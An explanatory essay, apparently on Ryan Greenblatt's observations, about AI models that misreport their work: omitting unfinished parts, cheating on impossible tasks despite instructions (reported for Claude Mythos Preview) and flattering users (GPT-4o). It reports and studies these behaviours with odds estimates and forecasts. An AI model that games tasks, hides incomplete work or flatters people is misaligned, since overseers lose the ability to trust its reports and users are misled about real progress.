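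Suppose that an honest but fallible model fails to mention an unfinished part of its work 10% of the time, and that a model that aims mainly to look good does so 70% of the time. If the two kinds of model are equally likely at the start, two independent omissions raise the odds that the model is the second kind to 49 to 1, or 98%. A sceptic will dispute the 10%, because long projects can exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, and an honest model might lose track of half of the unfinished parts and leave them out. If the rate is 50%, the same two omissions raise the probability to only about 66%.

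Greenblatt's observations partly support the sceptic. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the end of its context window. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete less often, and Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the larger window. But a lack of room doesn't explain the failed script, or the cases where models admit to an omission as soon as someone asks. The question may have prompted them to look again, so the admission shows that they could easily have found the omission, but not that they already knew about it.

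The evidence is mostly one expert's experience, and he acknowledges using the models in unusual ways, often running them for long periods without supervision on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming will see fewer of these problems. There is also some firmer evidence. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, yet Greenblatt notes that in the company's own tests it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to. The Hugging Face agents had a similar weakness. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

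If Greenblatt is right, neither the presence nor the absence of rare outbursts is good evidence of how well aligned a model is. Grok's developers could eliminate every antisemitic post and still have a model that misreports its work. But some rare failures may be extreme results of this more common failure. Greenblatt describes thinking a project is going well until he discovers how little the AI has achieved. He compares this to the experience of people who come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have made a great discovery. GPT-4o's flattery also looked like good work to the people who rated it.

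Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced by April 2027, on tasks equally close to the limit of what the models can do, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where even human experts disagree about whether an answer is good.
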